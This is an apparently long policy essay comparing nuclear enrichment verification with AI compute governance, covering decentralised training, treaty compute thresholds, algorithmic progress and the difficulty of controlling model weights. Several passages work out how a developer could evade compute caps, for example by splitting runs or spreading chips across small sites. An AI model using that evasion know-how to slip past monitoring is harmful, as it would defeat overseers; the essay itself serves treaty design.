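An operator who wants to turn reactor fuel into weapons-grade uranium can change the pipes so that the gas passes through more stages, or run the product through the same cascade again. Both methods leave evidence for inspectors, because pipes are visible and uranium travels in cylinders that inspectors can weigh and seal. In January 2023, IAEA inspectors visited Fordow unannounced and found that Iran had connected two cascades in a way it had not declared. Their samples contained particles enriched to 83.7 percent, well above the 60 percent that Iran acknowledged making. By then, Iran had also installed a cascade with pipework that made it easier to switch between arrangements.

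The operator of a cluster can switch it from answering customers' questions to training a new model with little difficulty, by stopping one program and starting another on the same chips and cables. Google has tested a system designed to do this routinely. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues simulated a training run that borrowed extra chips whenever they were free, as they might be at night. Four groups of chips worked throughout and up to twelve more joined and left, which cut the training time by 38 percent and produced a model that was about as good.

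Inspectors therefore have to work out what a cluster is doing from how it behaves. MIRI's *Summary* of its researchers' 2026 conference papers notes that chips behave differently when running different kinds of work, which Robi Rahman and Sabiha Tajdari use as the basis for detecting hidden training. The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted would let inspectors measure power, heat and network traffic, and rerun a declared job to check that it matches the owner's claim.

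Newer training methods make training harder to distinguish from inference. To train a model to reason, developers have it attempt many problems, score the attempts, and adjust the weights to favour the better ones. Making the attempts is ordinary inference. When the American company Prime Intellect trained its INTELLECT-2 model this way, the machines that made the attempts used four times as much compute as the machines that adjusted the weights. An inspector who sampled that network at random would mostly have found chips running inference.

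### Training on chips that are far apart

The centrifuges in a cascade have to stand in the same hall, because gas flows between them. Separate plants can share the work only by shipping cylinders of uranium, as Iran did between Natanz and Fordow. Until recently, the chips training a model had to be in one place too. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) describes how large companies can now train a model across several of their own data centres, and how volunteers or small firms can pool chips over the internet.

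Companies are interested in decentralized training partly because electricity is scarce. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a hypothetical run using 10 gigawatts across a dozen sites spread over thousands of kilometres, although Epoch AI expects developers to build larger single sites first. Reliability is another reason. In a conventional run, all the chips work in step, so one failure can stall them all. Douillard and his co-authors simulated 1.2 million chips that each failed once a year, which works out to a failure every 26 seconds. Conventional training did useful work only 58 percent of the time, compared with 88 percent when they divided the same chips into eight independent groups.

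The main technique is called DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication, and a group at Google DeepMind published it in 2023. Each site has a full copy of the model and trains it alone for many batches. The sites then combine the changes in their weights and continue from the new shared version. They can go up to 500 batches between exchanges with a small loss of quality, which reduces the traffic 500-fold. Developers can reduce it further by rounding the numbers they send and leaving out the smallest changes.

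The loss grows with the number of sites, because their copies of the model diverge between exchanges. Epoch AI calculates that going from one site to eight is equivalent to losing a third of the training compute. By a rough extrapolation, 10,000 sites, far more than anyone has tried, would need six times as much compute as a single cluster to produce an equally good model.

Google's largest published test was much smaller. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that a Google team trained a model with 12 billion weights across four regions of the United States, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second.

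*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the biggest training run over ordinary internet connections, at least as of March 2026. Anyone with suitable chips could join, and a blockchain recorded who had contributed. At least 70 participants took part over the run, up to 20 at a time, and each was expected to have at least eight Nvidia B200 chips. The sites alternated between 20 minutes of training and about 70 seconds of exchanging updates, so the chips were busy about 94.5 percent of the time. The resulting model has 72 billion weights. It scored 67.1 percent on a common test of general knowledge, against 65.6 percent for a model of similar size that Meta released in 2023, but did somewhat worse than Meta's model on several other tests.

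Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* that the largest successful run of this kind reached only about 0.1 percent of the scale of the leading models. The figure probably comes from Epoch AI, which estimated in December 2025 that the largest runs had used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ FLOP, about a thousandth of what xAI used for Grok 4. Covenant-72B falls within that range, at about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP by the usual rule of six operations per weight for each token of training text. Grok 4 dates from July 2025, so the share is probably lower when compared with the newest models.

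The gap may close, however. According to Epoch AI, the compute used in decentralised runs has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with about fivefold for the leading models. If both rates continued, decentralised runs would catch up in five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that they will, because contributors would have to supply enough chips. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, was fast enough at its peak for a run of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, roughly the scale of GPT-4. Hardware worth as much as the Bitcoin network's would allow about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, though Bitcoin pays its contributors well.

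Ordinary computers are a more remote worry, because no government could secretly recruit enough of them to train a leading model. Alexander reports Plan A's estimate that training one would take 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and personal computers, all linked together.

### Would slower links prevent training?

Scher and colleagues suggest that regulators could restrict the links between chips so that they could run existing models but not train new ones. They argue that, with the algorithms of 2025, training needs much faster links than inference. Inspectors can't see what program a chip is running, but they could check the cables between chips much as they would check the pipes of a cascade, and replacing thousands of cables takes time.

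A cap on link speed would have to be very low to prevent training across separate sites. In a simulation of eight data centres, Douillard and his team found that conventional training needed 198 gigabits a second and their own method needed 0.84. The treaty's definition of a connected cluster includes any group of chips whose servers exchange more than 25 gigabits a second. A cap at that speed would not have stopped the training of Google's 12-billion-weight model or Covenant-72B.

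Lidin and colleagues assume links that download at no more than 500 megabits a second, which is probably a mistake. Each site's update is about 2 gigabytes after compression, so downloading 20 of them at that speed would take more than ten minutes rather than 70 seconds. The 70 seconds would fit a speed of 500 megabytes (4 gigabits) a second, which is still less than a sixth of the treaty's threshold.

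At a much lower cap of 100 megabits a second, downloading those 20 updates would take about 53 minutes for every 20 minutes of training. The sites could exchange updates less often, but the model would be worse. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) measures this trade-off on a small model with 1.5 billion weights, trained across eight machines. Over links of 100 megabits a second, exchanging updates every 1,000 steps instead of every 100 raised the share of time the chips were busy from 36 to 85 percent. It also raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 18.7 to 28.2.

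Inference could mostly work under such a cap as long as the model fitted in one server, because text contains very little data. A server that produced 10,000 tokens a second would send out less than one megabit a second. But companies run their largest models on racks of 72 chips joined by very fast links, and a cap inside the rack would make those models much slower and more expensive to run.

If regulators exempted individual racks, each one would be a training site. A rack of 72 Blackwell chips has the computing power of roughly 180 H100s, nine times the minimum for a Covenant participant. A data centre with thousands of these racks could train a model by Google's method with only slow cables between them. On Epoch AI's extrapolation, 10,000 racks would do the useful work of about 1,700, but a company with enough chips could make up for the loss by training for longer. Training a model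 by having it practise on problems would lose less efficiency, because most of that work is inference, which needs little communication between racks.

### What sixteen chips can do

The treaty also bars anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) explains that this limit should prevent the training of superintelligence while exempting most household and personal use. An H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware.

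Sixteen H100s have a rated speed of about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. They would perform 5 × 10²³ operations in a year if they ran nonstop at that speed, or about 1.5 × 10²³ at a realistic 30 percent of it. Scher and colleagues assume more generously that the chips run 8-bit calculations, which are twice as fast, at 50 percent of the rated maximum. The table shows how long the chips would take to reach each of the treaty's limits.

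| Training compute | What the treaty does at this level | Time at 30 percent, 16-bit | Time at 50 percent, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | Monitoring begins | 24 days | 7 days |
| 10²³ FLOP | Ban on further training of an existing model | 8 months | 10 weeks |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban on training a new model | 6.7 years | 2 years |

The threshold protects the last row reasonably well for a single group of chips. It protects the middle row less well, because someone who downloaded a published model could exceed the limit on further training within a year, on equipment not monitored under the treaty.

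Several groups working together could also break the limit on new models. Seven sites with 16 H100s each, running at 30 percent utilization, would perform 10²⁴ operations in a year. To match a model trained with that much compute on a single cluster, they would need about ten sites, with chips worth about $5 million. Memory is another constraint, because 16 H100s can train a model of only about 80 billion weights unless the sites also split the model between them. Pluralis Research has done that over the internet, but only with small models.

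Covenant-72B came close to this in practice. A participant with eight B200s had about 20 H100-equivalents, slightly over the threshold. If each site had used six B200s, all of them would have been under the threshold, and the run would have taken about a third longer.

That would still have broken the treaty, which counts any chips "networked to perform workloads together" as one cluster, however slow the connection. But inspectors would have to find the chips. Scher and colleagues think a data centre with 100,000 chips would be easy to locate and one with fewer than 100 quite difficult, while it is unclear how easy it would be to find one with 1,000. Spreading chips over many small sites therefore makes them harder to find. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, a 2026 paper by researchers at MIRI, argues that regulations must be designed to detect and prevent illicit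 distributed training.

Training in secret is much harder at the scale of the leading models. A run a thousand times larger than the biggest decentralised ones would occupy about 4,000 sites of 16 H100s for a year, with about $2 billion of chips. Because training across separate sites is inefficient, it would actually need several times as many. Chip sales records and the number of people involved would probably reveal it. Scher and colleagues say the threshold might have to come down to eight H100-equivalents. That would double the number of sites a cheater needs, but inspectors would have to search for groups of chips that fit inside a single server.

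## Separative work and training compute

Governments limit machines and the connections between them to restrict the work the machines do. Enrichment plants measure this as separative work, and AI developers count arithmetic operations. Both units add up what thousands of machines contributed to one product. However, a cap on operations would become less effective as training methods improved, because developers would need fewer operations to produce an equally capable model. A cap on separative work would not have this problem, since better enrichment methods don't change the separative work needed for a given enriched product.

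### The separative work formula

An enrichment plant splits its uranium feed into a product with a higher concentration of uranium-235 and a waste stream, called tails, with a lower one. In 1941, the physicist Paul Dirac found a way to measure this separation. *Separation Theory*, a guide from the Federation of American Scientists, explains that he gave every batch of uranium a value that depends on its mass and concentration. Separative work is the value of the product plus the value of the tails, minus the value of the feed.

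The value of one kilogram is

V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

where x is the fraction of uranium-235 (0.9 for 90 percent) and ln is the natural logarithm. For the whole plant,

SWU = P V(xp) + T V(xt) − F V(xf)

where P, T and F are the masses of product, tails and feed in kilograms, and xp, xt and xf are the fractions of uranium-235 in each. The answer comes out in separative work units, or SWU.

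The value function V is zero for a half-and-half mixture and rises towards either pure isotope. Separating the isotopes produces both an enriched and a depleted stream, so almost pure uranium-238 has a high V even though few people want it.

The masses depend on each other, since whatever enters the plant must leave it. MIT's *Additional Note on Uranium Enrichment and Separative Work* (2001), a class note, describes two balances, one for all the uranium (F = P + T) and one for the uranium-235 (F xf = P xp + T xt). Together they give the feed needed for each kilogram of product:

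F / P = (xp − xt) / (xf − xt)

Making one kilogram of uranium enriched to 90 percent uranium-235 from natural uranium at 0.711 percent, with tails at 0.3 percent, takes 0.897 / 0.00411, or about 218 kg of feed, and leaves about 217 kg of tails. The values per kilogram are 1.758 for the product, 5.771 for the tails and 4.869 for the feed, so the separative work is 1.8 + 1,253.8 − 1,062.6, or about 193 SWU. The product accounts for less than 2 SWU of that total. The rest comes from the tails, which the plant depleted from 0.711 to 0.3 percent uranium-235.

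Enrichment companies sell SWU as a service. At the August 2025 spot price of $188 per SWU, the work in this kilogram would have cost about $36,000.

The operator's one real choice is how much uranium-235 to leave in the tails. Leaving 0.4 percent instead of 0.3 cuts the work to about 170 SWU but raises the feed to 288 kg. A country with plenty of uranium and few centrifuges can save work this way, but by the formula the kilogram takes at least about 130 SWU however much natural uranium the country uses.

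### Most of the work comes early

The formula also shows how much of the 193 SWU the plant has done when the uranium reaches a given enrichment level. The figures in the table are for a plant whose tails always contain 0.3 percent uranium-235.

| Enrichment level | Uranium needed at this level for 1 kg at 90 percent | SWU already done | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.67 percent | 26.6 kg | 124 | 64 percent |
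| 20 percent | 4.6 kg | 174 | 90 percent |
| 60 percent | 1.5 kg | 188 | 98 percent |
| 90 percent | 1 kg | 193 | 100 percent |

Any uranium Iran had already enriched to the 2015 deal's ceiling therefore needed only about a third of the total work to reach weapons grade. The earlier count of atoms made the first step look even larger because it gave every uranium-238 atom equal weight, although the last ones take more work to remove.

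By the usual figure, 99 percent of the work of reaching 90 percent is done once uranium is at 60 percent, which is slightly higher than the table's figure. The difference comes from the tails, the gas left over from enrichment. An operator in a hurry would not strip this gas down to 0.3 percent. If the operator set it aside at 20 percent, going from 60 to 90 percent would take only about 2.2 SWU per kilogram of product, and 99 percent of the work would already be done.

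### Counting operations

To estimate a model's training compute, multiply the number of chips by their rated speed, by the share of that speed they achieve in practice, and by the length of the run in seconds. Suppose a developer uses 50,000 H100s, each rated at 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and runs them at 30 percent of that speed for 90 days:

50,000 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.3 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP

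That is slightly above the 10²⁶ FLOP that Belfield reports as the emerging threshold for extra scrutiny.

Outsiders who don't know the hardware can work from the model instead. By the usual rule of six operations per weight for each token, the same budget would train a model with a trillion weights on about 19 trillion tokens. (Some models use only a fraction of their weights for each token, and then only those count.)

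The amount of computing in one operation depends on its precision. The same chips could perform twice as many operations in the same 90 days if the developer switched to 8-bit operations. A treaty that counted every operation alike would penalise the developer for switching, although the switch uses no more hardware or time.

### What each unit measures

The formula for separative work does not include the type of machine, the electricity used or the time taken. The kilogram in the example takes 193 SWU whether a centrifuge performs one SWU a year and needs 193 years, or performs five and needs 39. It would also have taken 193 SWU in older plants, which pushed uranium gas through porous barriers and used about fifty times as much electricity per SWU as centrifuges do. Physicists have worked since the 1970s on separating the isotopes with lasers. If they found a cheap way to do it, limits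 on centrifuges would be much less effective, but a kilogram of weapons-grade uranium would still take the same amount of separative work.

Urenco's *SWU Calculator* describes the separative work unit (SWU) as a measure of effort. The separative work in an enrichment task depends only on the quantities and uranium-235 concentrations of the feed, product and tails, so a more efficient process uses less energy but does the same amount of separative work. Training compute counts the operations actually performed, so a more efficient training method reduces it.

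A cap on operations accounts for faster chips. A developer who replaces H100s with newer chips finishes sooner but performs the same number of operations, just as a better centrifuge saves time without changing the SWU required. This is an advantage over counting chips, whose output changes with each generation. But better algorithms and data let a developer reach the same capability with fewer operations. AI researchers reduce the number needed every year, with no known lower limit, whereas no centrifuge design can reduce the 193 SWU.

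### How fast the required compute falls

Researchers usually call this algorithmic progress and express it as the factor by which the compute needed for a fixed level of capability falls in a year. Scher and colleagues cite *Algorithmic progress in language models*, by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024). Ho and colleagues gathered more than 200 evaluations of language models published from 2012 to 2023, which recorded how well each model predicted standard texts such as Wikipedia articles. They fitted an equation in which a model's errors shrink as it gets more weights and more data, and each passing year has the same effect as a further increase in both. They estimate that the compute needed halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a little under threefold a year, with a range of about 1.8 to 6.3. The estimate covers only pre-training,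 the main run on a huge body of text.

A later estimate, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), is twice as high, with the compute needed to reach a given capability falling sixfold a year. Ho, Denain and colleagues put 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale of capability, so that they could compare models that had never taken the same test. To separate the effect of compute from the effect of better methods, they estimated how much capability a developer gains from extra compute alone. They used three generations of Meta's Llama models, because within each generation the sizes differed but the methods did not. The sixfold figure is the average over the three generations. The Llama 2 models alone imply about fourfold and the Llama 3.1 models about twentyfold, and the full range runs from no progress to fiftyfold. The spread comes largely from the estimated gain from extra compute,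 which is based on twelve models.

The highest estimates concern catch-up, the compute that later developers need to match a leader's earlier results. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks how quickly the compute needed to reach fixed scores has fallen. The median trend was a 16-fold drop per year, and a weighted average gave 60-fold. Its forecast for the next year is about 20-fold, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 200. These numbers probably overstate progress in general ability, since later developers often prepare their models for the tests used in the comparison. They can also train on the leaders' outputs, which is a way of reusing existing models.

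The catch-up rate still matters most for a cap, because the regulator wants to know when a follower working below the cap will be able to do what once took a training run above it.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews published estimates ranging from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year and settles on about tenfold, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50. It acknowledges that all this evidence is weak, because developers seldom publish their training compute, tests become too easy within a couple of years, and statistical models often assume that every laboratory has equally good methods at any given time. One critic calculated that this last assumption could have made an estimate from the same author's earlier work up to nine times too fast.

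Some of the disagreement may be about what the estimates measure. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports experiments in which an MIT group trained old and new designs at a range of small scales. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, had a 6.3-fold advantage over the older LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and a 26-fold advantage at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extrapolated to 10²³ FLOP, the advantage of modern methods over the LSTM exceeds 20,000-fold, or about 2.2-fold per year. The switch to the transformer accounts for 72 percent of the gain on a logarithmic scale, and a better balance between model size and data for most of the rest. The other innovations tested gave small improvements, less than tenfold in total, that did not grow with scale.

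If that is right, much of what looks like steady invention is developers getting more out of a few old ideas as they scale up. But the conclusion extrapolates from experiments of at most 10¹⁸ FLOP to runs 100,000 times bigger. The experiments also left out improvements in training data, which Epoch AI suspects account for most of the recent progress. Companies now filter their text heavily, write artificial examples for the tasks they care about, and spend billions of dollars on data.

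### Three years under a fixed cap

Suppose governments banned training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP today and never revised the figure. The table shows the effect of the cap after three years at four rates of progress in training methods. The second column gives the compute needed with today's methods to match the capability that 10²⁶ FLOP would produce in three years. The third gives the compute a developer would need in three years to match a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today.

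| Yearly fall in compute needed | The cap after three years, in today's terms | Compute needed to match today's 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 8 × 10²⁶ | 1.3 × 10²⁵ |
| 3-fold | 2.7 × 10²⁷ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 6-fold | 2.2 × 10²⁸ | 4.6 × 10²³ |
| 16-fold | 4.1 × 10²⁹ | 2.4 × 10²² |

With threefold progress, the cap has loosened by a factor of 27, and with sixfold progress, by a factor of 216. The sixfold row ends at about the amount of compute that volunteers used to train Covenant-72B over ordinary internet connections. Sixteen H100s, the most that the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored, would take about three years to do that much computation.

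The lower rows are somewhat doubtful. Ho and colleagues warn in their 2024 study that they saw no direct example of the enormous reductions in compute that their trend implies over a decade, and that their work is not compelling evidence that very small models can match much larger ones. Comparisons over shorter periods do support the general trend. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, trained with about as much compute as GPT-3, scores far higher on a widely used knowledge test, and estimates that this implies a two- to fivefold efficiency gain a year.

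A cap on training compute would still slow AI down. On the capability scale in Ho and colleagues' 2025 study, the best models have been gaining about 0.55 points a year, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. With training compute frozen, better methods alone would add about 0.3 points a year, though the figure could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5. At 0.3, an improvement as large as that from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 would take about two years instead of one.

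Enrichment limits don't loosen in this way. Iran accepted a limit of 3.67 percent in 2015, and enriching uranium from that level to 90 percent will take the same amount of separative work in 2055 as it did in 2015 and 2025.

### Compute after pre-training

The estimates above mostly cover pre-training, but developers have been moving compute into later stages. Every model that set a new record on the 2025 scale after October 2024 was a reasoning model, which is trained to solve problems after pre-training. Epoch AI says there is too little public information about compute at this stage to estimate a trend, so the published rates don't fully capture progress there.

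A cap can cover this later training, and the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues has a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP on further training of an existing model. But regulators must decide which compute to count. A rule that counted only weight updates, and not the model's attempts at problems, would have missed four-fifths of the compute that went into INTELLECT-2.

Compute spent running the finished model is harder to bring under a training cap. A user can have a model reason at greater length, or attempt the same question many times and keep the best answer. If a model solves a certain problem in one attempt out of ten, the chance that at least one of 50 attempts succeeds is over 99 percent. When the user can check the answers, as with a computer program that either runs or doesn't, this is nearly as good as having a much better model. The user uses 50 times as much inference compute and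 does no training. Ansari cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos that lists this among four ways to get around a compute threshold. Uranium has no equivalent, because a kilogram at 60 percent stays at 60 percent until its owner puts it back through the centrifuges.

### Lowering the cap

One response is to lower the cap as methods improve. Scher and colleagues would let the parties to their treaty change the thresholds during negotiations or afterwards.

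If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold a year, the treaty would have to lower its ban on training runs from those above 10²⁴ FLOP to those above 10²² in a little over four years to keep that capability out of reach. At sixfold a year, it would have to do so in about two and a half. A single H100 running at 30 percent of its rated speed performs nearly 10²² operations in a year, so the ban would then apply to a run that one chip could do, and the limit of 16 unmonitored chips would no longer serve its purpose unless it fell as well.

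Nobody knows the right schedule either. If negotiators planned for threefold progress a year and the true rate were sixfold, the cap would be eight times too loose after three years. If they planned for sixfold and the true rate were twofold, it would be 27 times too strict and would ban a lot of harmless work. They could correct the schedule by testing new models trained near the limit, but someone would have to train those models with the best available methods, which the treaty is meant to discourage.

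Regulators so far have felt more pressure to raise compute thresholds than to lower them. The EU's AI Act presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP pose a systemic risk. It allows the figure to be updated but gives no formula for doing so. Ansari reports that a group of researchers has recommended raising it to 10²⁶, because the compute used for leading models has been doubling about every six months. A threshold meant to pick out the few largest systems has to rise over time, while one meant to keep a dangerous capability out of reach has to fall. Belfield's proposal is mainly of the first type and the treaty is of the second, so their thresholds would need to move in opposite directions.

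### Restricting research

Scher and colleagues would rather stop the improvement itself. Their treaty would prohibit research that advances AI towards superintelligence and research that would make the treaty harder to verify, such as better methods for training on scattered chips. Inspectors would enforce this partly by interviewing researchers and protecting whistleblowers.

The MIT results give this plan some support. If the biggest gains appear only in large runs, a cap on compute also slows the discovery of better methods, because nobody can test an idea at the scale where its benefits appear. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* makes a similar point. It puts the transformer's advantage at 10- to 50-fold in large runs, while some other scale-dependent innovations gave little benefit or did harm in small ones. Under a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP, researchers could still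 use everything they already know about training at that size, but they would have trouble finding out what works at 10²⁷.

But finding the next idea as important as the transformer might not require a large training run. Sastry and colleagues note that researchers invented the transformer with about as much data and compute as others had used before. Inspectors who watched only for large clusters would have noticed nothing unusual. The ban would also have to cover work on training data, which looks much less like AI research. A company that hires chemists to write and grade chemistry problems may do more to make the next model capable than a company that studies its architecture.

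Another difficulty is that AI systems could do the research, since a training cap leaves existing chips free to run existing models, some of which could look for better algorithms. Epoch AI discusses whether this could set off a feedback loop, in which better software makes AI systems better at improving software. The loop speeds up if each doubling of research effort yields more than one doubling of software efficiency, and estimates of that yield range from below one to above one. If progress depends on ever larger training runs, a cap would hold the loop back. Scher and colleagues prefer not to rely on that, and their ban covers research by people and AI systems alike.

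Inspectors could see the rotors, test stands and uranium gas needed for the centrifuge tests that the Iran deal limited, but an AI researcher can send a better algorithm to data centres around the world in an afternoon.

### What the finished product reveals

Inspectors can recalculate the separative work at an enrichment plant from measurements of the uranium alone. They weigh the cylinders of feed, product and tails, measure the uranium-235 concentration in each, and put the results into the separative work formula. The total uranium and the uranium-235 in the feed must each equal the amounts in the product and tails combined, so a false figure for one stream will not agree with the others.

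Suppose a plant reports producing 1,000 kg of uranium enriched to 3.67 percent in a year, with tails at 0.3 percent. It should have used about 8,200 kg of natural uranium and performed about 4,660 SWU. If its centrifuges could have performed 6,000 SWU in that time, about 1,340 SWU are unexplained. That would be enough to produce 7 kg of uranium at 90 percent, though the operator would also have needed about 1.5 tonnes of undeclared feed. The machines may have stood idle for part of the year, which is why inspectors also want cameras and seals. But inspectors can calculate how much work is unexplained and how much undeclared feed would have been needed to use it.

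Uranium dust provides a second check that doesn't depend on the operator's records. The particles from Fordow were enriched to 83.7 percent, which contradicted Iran's account of what it was making. Iran attributed them to an accidental fluctuation. The dust proved that some uranium had reached that level but could not show how much.

A file of model weights contains much less evidence of its history. An inspector can count the weights, but to estimate the training compute they also need to know how much text the developer used in training, which the file does not record. One model could have taken ten times as much compute to train as another of the same size. Testing the model isn't enough either, because a strong result could come from a large training run or from a good algorithm. To estimate compute from capability, an inspector would have to know how good the developer's methods were,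 and developers closely guard that information.

The difference also affects whether splitting up a job can hide it. Ansari describes a RAND analysis of BLOOM, a language model that took about 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP to train. In theory, its developers could have disguised the run as 58 jobs of 10²² FLOP, each small enough to escape attention. An enrichment plant gains nothing by dividing its work into 58 batches, because the concentration of the final product reflects the work done in all of them.

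### Training records

In 2023, Yonadav Shavit proposed a system that would give inspectors the missing history. Ansari's account of it begins with an earlier technique called proof-of-learning. During training, a developer saves copies of the weights at regular intervals and records which data the chips processed in between. A checker picks an interval, repeats the training from the earlier copy on the recorded data, and sees whether the result matches the later copy. Faking a convincing record is meant to be harder than doing the training.

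Shavit would build this into the chips' firmware, which would periodically save a snapshot of the weights and compute a hash of it, a short code that changes if anyone alters the snapshot. The chip would store the code or send it to a server that the inspectors trust. Inspectors would later choose some chips at random and require the owner to produce a training record that accounts for the codes. Cryptographic methods could prove the record correct without revealing anything else, but they are far too slow for a large training run, so Shavit suggests that the two sides agree on a neutral cluster where they can repeat parts of the training without exposing the model.

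Sampling would make the scheme practical. If a cheat used 10,000 of a million registered chips and inspectors examined 500 of the million at random, the chance of missing all the cheat's chips would be less than one percent. Unregistered chips would not be in the sample, so the scheme still depends on finding them.

With reliable records, inspectors could account for the work done by chips much as they do for centrifuges. They could calculate how many operations a cluster was capable of during the year, subtract the work in its records, and ask about the rest. The records would also reveal a run split into 58 pieces, because each piece would start from the weights that the last one produced. This accounting would verify the number of operations but would not show how capable the model was.

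In an April 2026 review, Ansari put both training records and meters that count operations on the chip in the category "requires R&D", meaning that they are plausible but have no working prototypes. One proposed meter would place thousands of tiny circuits on each chip. The circuits would use up an allowance as the chip worked and stop the chip when the allowance ran out. By the designer's figures, 10,000 of these circuits would take up less than one percent of an H100. Nvidia's chips already count their own operations, but Nvidia built the counters to find faults, and an owner who controls the firmware could probably tamper with them.

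Software that classifies jobs from power use, network traffic and similar signals is further along. It has identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy on cloud systems where nobody was hiding anything, but researchers have not tested it systematically against an operator who disguises the work. The EU and the United States have based their rules on figures that developers report about themselves, and neither has set up an independent technical check. Sastry and colleagues list among the attractions of computing power that it "can be easily measured, reported, and verified". Developers can measure and report it, but verifying it remains a research problem for a government that distrusts them.

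Ansari cites an estimate that chipmakers would need 18 months to four years to develop such hardware, and that it would take another four years before enough of the world's chips had it. If the compute needed for a given capability kept falling threefold a year over those 5.5 to 8 years, 10²⁴ FLOP would then achieve what takes 400 to 6,500 times as much compute today. The evidence does not guarantee that the decline will continue that long.

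## Enriched stockpile and model weights

If chips ever keep reliable training records, inspectors will be able to account for the work that went into a model. The Iran deal also capped the product of enrichment, at 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride, which contains about 200 kg of uranium. Training yields a product too, the file of weights, but to cap it, negotiators would need a quantity they could add up like kilograms.

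### Why a limit in kilograms works

A kilogram of enriched uranium can be in only one place at a time. Its owner can put it into a reactor or a bomb, but not both. Enriched uranium is a rival good, as chips are, but unlike chips, it is consumed when used.

That is why material accountancy can follow a stock from one inspection to the next. By September 2021, for example, Iran's stock had fallen by 799.7 kg in about three months. Punja, in *IAEA again highlights Iranian nuclear concerns*, reports the agency's explanation that Iran had fed uranium enriched up to 2 percent back into its centrifuges to make uranium enriched up to 5 percent. This reduces the total because, with tails at 0.3 percent, making each kilogram at 5 percent uses about 2.8 kg at 2 percent, and the other 1.8 kg leaves as tails, which no longer count as enriched.

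The IAEA expects an enrichment plant to account for its uranium to within about 0.2 percent. For a stock of 440 kg enriched to 60 percent, that is an error of less than 1 kg, which is small compared with the roughly 42 kg needed for one bomb. The agency's guidelines also call for it to verify highly enriched uranium every month, according to Ynet's *Verifying Iran's enriched uranium stock is 'long overdue', IAEA report says*.

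A country can also get rid of enriched uranium in front of witnesses. In the first half of 2014, under an interim agreement, Iran diluted about half of its 20 percent uranium hexafluoride to 5 percent or less while IAEA inspectors watched. On 28 December 2015 Iran shipped more than 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium material to Russia in exchange for natural uranium. Less than three weeks later the IAEA confirmed that Iran's remaining stock was under 300 kg, and the 2015 nuclear deal took effect.

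### Copying a file

DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion weights, takes up about 700 gigabytes. A single 20-terabyte hard disk holds 28 copies. Sending a copy over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes about an hour and a half. Its developers estimate that the final training run cost about $5.6 million in chip rental, while the disk space for another copy costs less than $50.

Running a model doesn't use up its weights. The chips read the weights to produce each token but don't change them. Any number of people can hold copies without leaving less for anyone else. Sastry and colleagues call trained models "non-rivalrous" for this reason, and group them with data and algorithms as inherently difficult to control.

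The table compares the weights with enriched uranium and with chips, which are rival but survive use.

| | Enriched uranium | AI chip | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can two people use it at once for different jobs? | No | No | Yes, with a copy each |
| Does using it consume it? | Yes | No | No |
| What does a second one cost? | About $36,000 in separative work for 1 kg at 90 percent, plus 218 kg of natural uranium | About $30,000 for an H100 | Less than $50 |
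| What does the owner have left after a theft? | A smaller stock | Fewer chips | The same file |

A treaty limit on the number of copies of a model would be meaningless, because a country with one copy could make nine more in an afternoon and a thousand the following week. A limit on total gigabytes would also fail, because engineers can store each weight in half a byte instead of one or two. This halves or quarters the file size and usually reduces the model's ability only slightly.

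The only meaningful limit on copies of model weights would be zero. Arms control has the same problem with living organisms. The World Health Organization authorises just two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, to keep the smallpox virus. Nobody sets the limit in grams, because a laboratory with one vial can grow more. A limit of zero is also hard to check. In 2014, staff clearing a storeroom on the campus of the US National Institutes of Health found forgotten vials of smallpox from the 1950s.

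Accountancy also cannot detect the theft of model weights. If someone steals 10 kg of uranium, the next inspection finds 10 kg missing, but copying the weights leaves the owner's file in place and the same size. Only the computer's own logs could reveal the theft.

### Dilution and erasure

To dilute uranium, an operator mixes a stream of enriched gas with a stream of natural or depleted gas. Bringing 1 kg at 60 percent down to 3.67 percent takes about 19 kg of natural uranium. Inspectors can measure the flow and enrichment of both streams and of the mixture, and the three sets of figures have to agree. Between 1993 and 2013, Russia diluted 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium this way, enough for about 20,000 warheads. American monitors followed the work at the Russian plants, and American power stations used the product as fuel.

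A country can undo dilution, but only by enriching the uranium again. If Iran diluted 440.9 kg at 60 percent to 3.67 percent, it would have about 8.8 tonnes of reactor-grade uranium. Enriching it all back to 60 percent would take about 14,000 SWU, or about three years for the 5,060 centrifuges the deal allowed. Diluting the stock would therefore delay a return to 60 percent by a known amount of time, and shipping the diluted uranium abroad would delay it longer.

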